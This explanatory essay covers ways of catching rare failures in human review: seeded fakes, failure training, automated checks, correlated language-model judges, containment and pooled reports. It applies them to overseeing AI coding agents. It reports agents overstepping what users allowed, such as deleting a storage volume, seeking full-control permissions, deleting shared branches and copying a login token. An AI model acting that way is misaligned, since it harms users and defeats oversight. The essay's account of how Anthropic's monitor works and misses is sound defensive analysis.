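A seeded failure is a harmless fake placed among real items to test or train the person checking them. Airports use this method in X-ray screening, where it is called "threat image projection". Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it. If not, staff search the bag.

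With fakes in 2 percent of items, someone who reviews 100 a day would see two fakes a day and 50 in five weeks. Suppose the reviewer catches 40 of the 50. The estimated hit rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11

or 11 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many fakes.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data on whether such scores are meaningful. It covers about 1.2 million responses to fake images by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. With about 100 images per screener, reliability was 0.7, so 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is good enough for a first impression of a screener, but not for deciding who needs retraining. By the last six months,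 a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per screener, more than any of them had seen.

The scores became less informative because nearly everyone had become good at spotting the fakes. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved at their job or just grown familiar with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

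The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the 1,184 tests analysed. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the fakes had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 85 percent instead of 79. The scores help to rank screeners, but they overestimate how many real threats a screener would catch because some of the fakes look artificial and are too easy to spot.

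With seeding, a screener who has only seen fake threats may also come to assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that the suspicious item is not a fake. That item could be a real bomb. This is one reason Buser and colleagues do not consider the fakes a substitute for covert tests. The airport's system also recorded no usable false-alarm rate, and without one, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

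### Bursts of frequent targets

Fake failures might improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 test of this idea by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2 percent of which contained a target, and did not learn whether their answers were right. Ten times during the search, they got a burst of 40 bags, half of which contained targets, and did learn whether they were right. With these bursts, people missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones.

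They also raised more false alarms, because the bursts had made them more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other items. In later studies, baggage screeners and specialists who examine cells for cancer also became better at telling the two apart. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that screeners were better at finding threats in a set of bags that contained many, and that the improvement carried over to the next set, in which threats were rare again.

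Chen and Howe note that the improvement wears off over a few dozen items, so a reviewer would need bursts throughout the day. At the ratio Wolfe used, a reviewer would have to check another 40 items in bursts for every 100 real ones.

Chen and Howe instead tried keeping targets common all the time. In Australia, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. In the alternative they tested, only one person looked at each image, and the time saved was used to view extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 percent. The participants, who were not radiologists, knew about the extra images and their purpose. They found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and neither of the two experiments showed a convincing gain in sensitivity.

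Making reviewers more willing to report problems can still be useful. If missing a bad command does thousands of times as much harm as stopping a good one, most reviewers flag too few commands, and showing them fake bad ones helps correct this. In a clinic where false alarms lead to biopsies, flagging more cases may do more harm than good.

Feedback after every item makes people more reluctant to report a target. Caruso and colleagues explain that feedback given only during bursts has the opposite effect, because people use the bursts to judge how common targets are. A programmer who reviews an agent's commands should therefore be told about the fakes, but not get a reassuring message after each harmless command.

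Fake failures also have to resemble the real ones. In another of Wolfe's experiments, people searching for any kind of tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But putting a water bottle in 44 percent of bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 percent. This seriously limits the method when failures are unexplained, because nobody can fake a failure that nobody has imagined. A team can seed deletions outside the task or false reports of success, since agents have done both, but a good score shows only that the reviewer can catch those kinds of failure.

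A team can plant fakes in approval prompts by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did in its study of testers. To score individual reviewers, an employer would have to plant fakes for weeks, tell reviewers about the programme, and reveal each fake immediately after the decision so that nobody wastes time investigating it.

### Training with real failures

People can also experience failures before they start work. In a 2008 spacecraft simulation by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants saw the automated aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others knew only that it might. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

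A companion experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), used the same simulation to study missed alarms. All 23 engineering students in the analysis were warned that the aid could fail. During training, the aid also missed two of the ten faults for about half of them. All of them then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid reported nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

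| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while all seemed well | 14 | 19 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The two groups differed greatly at the first missed fault, although each percentage comes from only about ten people. By the second missed fault they were nearly equal, presumably because the group that did worse at first had learned from that fault what the warning had not taught them. In ordinary work, they would have learned it from a real accident.

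The training did not carry over from one kind of failure to another. Near the end of one experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with about equal numbers in each group. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong. In the other experiment, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Operators seem to learn that a particular function can fail, rather than that the machine is fallible in general. Training therefore has to include a failure of each function that matters, which again requires someone to anticipate those failures.

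Neither experiment shows how long the benefit lasts. The students were tested straight after their training, whereas an operator might wait years for a failure. The benefit may fade, since programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues became less careful after a single success. Regular practice would address this but take up working time. Training with an aid that fails on two of ten faults also gives trainees a misleading idea of one that fails once in 10,000. They should be told the real rate too, or some may stop using a system worth keeping.

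### Automated checks and the flags they raise

A program can inspect every action without fatigue and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. How useful this is depends mainly on the program's false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of a million actions are bad, and a check catches 89 percent of the bad actions but wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the good ones. It would raise 89 true flags and about 4,000 false ones, so about one flag in 46 would be real.

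Combining the two rates is only illustrative, because they come from different tests of Anthropic's automated check and Anthropic kept revising the check. The 89 percent is the share of planted commands the check blocked in the study of testers. The 0.4 percent comes from an earlier evaluation on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions.

The earlier evaluation shows how much the two rates trade off. According to Anthropic, the check has two stages, each using a language model. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons through only what the first has flagged. Anthropic measured the hit rate on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

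| Check | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True flags per million actions | False flags | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 93 | 85,000 | 1 in 911 |
| Both stages, real cases | 83% | 0.4% | 83 | 4,000 | 1 in 49 |
| Both stages, planted commands | 89% | 0.4% | 89 | 4,000 | 1 in 46 |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the flags and misses ten more of the 100 bad actions. The 83 percent hit rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be ten points higher or lower, but this hardly changes the proportion of flags that mark bad actions.

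Filtering greatly improves the reviewer's task by raising the share of bad actions from one in 10,000 in the original stream to one in 46 among the flags. At 100 items a day, reading a million actions takes 40 years, while reading the 4,089 flags takes about eight weeks. The reviewer also sees about two bad actions a day, so a good filter provides some of the benefit of seeding, with real failures instead of fakes.

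Bad actions can still get past either the check or the reviewer. If the reviewer overlooks 30 percent of the 89 bad actions that the check flags, as the radiologists did with cancers at a similar base rate, the two together catch 62 of the 100. The reviewer never sees the 11 that the check let through. Someone should also read a random sample of unflagged actions, though it will almost never contain a bad one, and run known bad actions through the check to confirm that it still works. Tracking the number of flags over time, as hospitals can do with alerts, would reveal a sudden drop.

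When Claude Code's check flags an action, it blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way or asks the user, so most flags don't go to a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to take over. If no user is present, it ends the run. A false alarm usually leads to one more attempt instead of an interruption, so a fairly high rate of false alarms is tolerable. But a user may never learn that the agent tried something dangerous, so nobody treats the attempt as a warning unless somebody reads the log.

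The number of blocks is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one block. Depending on how long Gusto's sessions are, most of its blocks could therefore be false alarms.

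In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant better than any program does, which is a good reason to ask them about unclear cases. The check also receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the results of those commands, so it can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to delete or made the name up.

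Anthropic says the check is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Some actions skip the check, including reading files and editing files inside the project, where version control lets people undo changes.

### The cry-wolf effect

A person who receives 45 false alarms for every true one may stop taking alarms seriously. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. They distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (doing other work while the alarm is silent). False alarms reduce compliance, while missed dangers reduce reliance.

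*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared the effects of an alert's misses and false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course, helped by an alert that was wrong about a quarter of the time. In each set of 80 aircraft, the alert missed 10 that were on a collision course and gave 10 false alarms for one group of 12 pilots. For another 12, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms.

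The group with more false alarms responded about a second later in some conditions, a mild cry-wolf effect. But these pilots detected conflicts much more accurately and steered better, probably because they could trust the alarm to sound if there was a conflict and didn't have to keep looking at the traffic display. The gain in accuracy was larger than Wickens and Colcombe could explain. They conclude that designers are right to accept more false alarms to avoid misses, within limits.

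Those limits probably exclude the agent example. About 70 percent of the pilots' alerts in the second experiment were true, compared with 2 percent of the flags above. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect may grow when well under half of alerts are true. Someone reviewing an agent's flags is in a position closer to that of nurses at the Mayo Clinic, who took no action on 98 percent of prompts about suicide risk.

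One proposed remedy is graded alarms, which show how likely or serious a danger is so that people can respond quickly to the worst cases and leave the rest. Suppose a check could sort its 4,089 flags into 200 urgent ones, 60 of them for bad actions, and 3,889 others, 29 of them for bad actions. Three in ten urgent flags would then be correct, compared with about one in 134 of the others. Someone who read only the urgent flags would find about two-thirds of the flagged bad actions by reading about a twentieth of the flags.

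The evidence for graded alarms is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe compared a two-level with a three-level alert and found no general benefit from the third level. In some conditions it made pilots slower or worse at steering. An earlier study had found that graded alarms helped people when their other task was difficult. Grading may suit reviewers reading a list of flags better than pilots, because reviewers can take minutes to interpret a signal and pilots have only seconds. But reviewers may stop reading the lower grade, and an unexplained failure could easily end up there because it doesn't resemble anything the check was built to find.

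### When one model checks another

A second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If two checks each let through 11 of 100 bad actions, and their errors are independent, only about one gets past both. But if the second check misses half of what the first missed, five or six get past both.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points on that set. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers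 and had different designs.

This measure is only indirect evidence about checking an agent's actions. A check that either allows or blocks commands can be wrong about a dangerous one only by allowing it, so what matters is whether two models fail on the same commands. But Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

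Later work supports this conclusion. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It warns that people may defer more to AI oversight just as its blind spots become harder to find. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors are about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one, and proposes giving less weight to agreement among models that share errors. Using a different kind of program may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

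People also have this problem. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe's finding that when one searcher misses a rare target, a second searcher tends to miss it too. A second model or reviewer may therefore miss the same failures as the first. It is more promising to pair a language model with a simple rule, such as refusing every deletion of live data or stopping a job that changes more than 1,000 records. Such a rule doesn't take the task into account, but it won't fail merely because a command looks reasonable. A team can test all its checks on the same seeded failures and count how many failures every check misses.

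### Fewer and weightier decisions

Claude Code users seem to think more about plans than about single commands, but reviewing a plan can't catch an action that isn't in it. The agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume during a routine task, and that deletion was presumably not in any plan the user could have read.

Prompting the reviewer only before irreversible actions would cover that case. If one action in 100 is irreversible and all the bad ones are among them, a reviewer of 100 actions a day gets one prompt a day instead of 100, and the share of dangerous prompts rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The reviewer still meets a real failure only once in 100 working days, so they have fewer prompts to check but gain no more experience of real failures. This method also slows seeding, since even with a fake in every tenth prompt, producing 50 fakes would take two years.

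Someone has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. A file edit is easy to undo if the project keeps old versions, but a routine-looking command can have effects that aren't clear from its name. Anthropic describes a case adapted from its internal log in which a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Whoever lists the irreversible actions may leave out cancelling a job because it sounds harmless, even though the job could belong to a colleague.

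A prompt can also ask people to check their answer, with a question such as "Are you sure?", rather than just click. Chen and Howe report that in easy visual searches, letting people correct their answers or making them wait before answering removed the extra misses, which came from pressing "nothing there" out of habit. In harder searches, neither confirming an answer nor a compulsory delay helped. This suggests that a prompt won't help people who haven't recognised a danger, because they will confirm their mistake.

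Asking for a reason might work better, because the reviewer has to state what the action will do. Someone who types "deletes the test volume I created this morning" has made a claim that a colleague or a program can check against the volume's creation date. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that users record their own judgement before they see the agent's. No one seems to have directly tested how many rare failures this would catch. If the prompt appears dozens of times a day, people will probably paste in the same sentence each time.

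### Containment

All the methods so far depend on a person or program recognising a bad action. Containment limits the harm from every action, including those nobody would have thought to look for.

The most direct safeguard is to give the agent access only to what its task requires. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control over the account. An automated check stopped it, but the attempt would also have failed if the agent had lacked permission to grant that role. Stricter isolation takes more work because a sandbox needs a new setting for each new ability, and an agent that must reach the network or the user's own computer can't run entirely inside one.

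Delaying a deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. If PocketOS's hosting provider had disconnected the volume at once but erased it only after a week, the company would have noticed that its software had stopped working and could have reconnected the volume. Even if people had a 50 percent chance of noticing each day, they would have a 99 percent chance of noticing within a week (1 − 0.5⁷). The provider would have to store the data for an extra week, and the delay would cause some inconvenience when a deletion is urgent, such as when a customer demands that a company remove personal data.

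Backups work similarly, but they have to go back to before the failure began. A company that keeps 30 days of backups can't recover from an error that has been corrupting records for three months, because every copy contains the error. The lead-test reminder in Boston was broken for even longer, 850 days. Staff also have to practise restoring the data, since a backup can fail without anyone noticing.

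In a staged release, a new version of a system first handles a small share of the work. This limits how many people a bad version can affect, but it's a poor way to discover rare failures. If the first stage covers 1,000 tasks, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing. By the rule of three, the stage would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. Small stages are much better at exposing faults that affect everyone in a particular group, such as one that stops reminders for all two-year-olds, provided someone counts the reminders for that group.

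Backups cannot undo a leaked password, a published file or a radiation overdose. Containment can also hide the failures it makes harmless. The Therac-20's protective circuits, for example, hid a software bug that killed patients on the Therac-25. Each time a safeguard acts, someone should therefore record and review the event, and count the underlying failure even if it caused no harm.

### Pooling reports

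An event that one operator sees once in a career can be common across an industry. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake once in ten million actions. Someone who reviews 100 actions each working day would see it about once every 400 years, but 10,000 such reviewers together would see it every ten working days on average. They could then look for what the cases had in common, which nobody can do with a single event.

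Aviation has organised ways to pool reports of failures. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to a database run by NASA, which has no power to fine them or take away their licences. Manufacturers and accident investigators also collect reports of faults from many airlines. The Qantas crew of December 2008 had never experienced the failure that occurred on flight 72, but they had a procedure to follow because Airbus had learned from it.

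In other cases, reports did not reach the people who needed them. If the hospitals that used the Therac-25 had been able to share reports, the one in Yakima might not have believed AECL's assurance that there had been no similar injuries. Reports can also be too slow or too vague, as they were between the two Lion Air flights.

Companies pool records of AI agents' failures mainly internally. Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour and used examples from it to shape the rules of its automated check. One agent deleted branches of a shared project after misreading an instruction, and another copied an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster. A single employee might have attributed either incident to bad luck. A customer's log would add cases that never arise at the agent's developer, and catalogues such as METR's collect some of these from public accounts.

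Such catalogues can't provide a failure rate, and people are more likely to voluntarily report dramatic events than silent ones. A useful report about an agent would include its commands and their results, its permissions, and the versions of the model and harness, because the same product can behave differently after an update. It should also give the number of similar tasks that ended normally. Companies may hesitate to share this information, since logs contain customers' data and reveal embarrassing mistakes. Aviation addressed this reluctance by sending reports to a body that removes names and can't punish the people who wrote them.

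### Which problems each method addresses

The four problems need different remedies, and a method that helps with one can make another worse. Where there is little evidence, the entries below are based on how the method works rather than on a direct test.

| Method | Over-trust | Missed detection | Abandonment | Normalization of deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded failures | Helps, because reviewers expect to find something | Helps, for the kinds of failure seeded | May worsen it if people mistake fakes for real failures | Helps a little, if the team keeps its passing score fixed |
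| Failure training | Helps, for the function that failed in training | Helps, but for an unknown time | May help if trainees learn the real failure rate | Little effect |
| Automated checks with human review | May worsen it, if people rely on the check | Helps most when false alarms are few | May help, because blocking one action can replace giving up the system | May worsen it if nobody reads the log of blocked actions |
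| Fewer, weightier decisions | May help, by leaving time for each decision | Probably helps, for the actions selected | Little effect | Helps if reviewers record reasons that others check |
| Containment | May worsen it, because errors seem harmless | Doesn't improve it, but makes a miss cheaper | Helps, because people can keep using the system with less at stake | May worsen it by hiding failures |
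| Pooled reports | Helps, by showing that failures happen elsewhere | Helps, by showing people what to look for | Helps, by supplying a failure rate and a known response | Helps, because outsiders can question what one group accepts |
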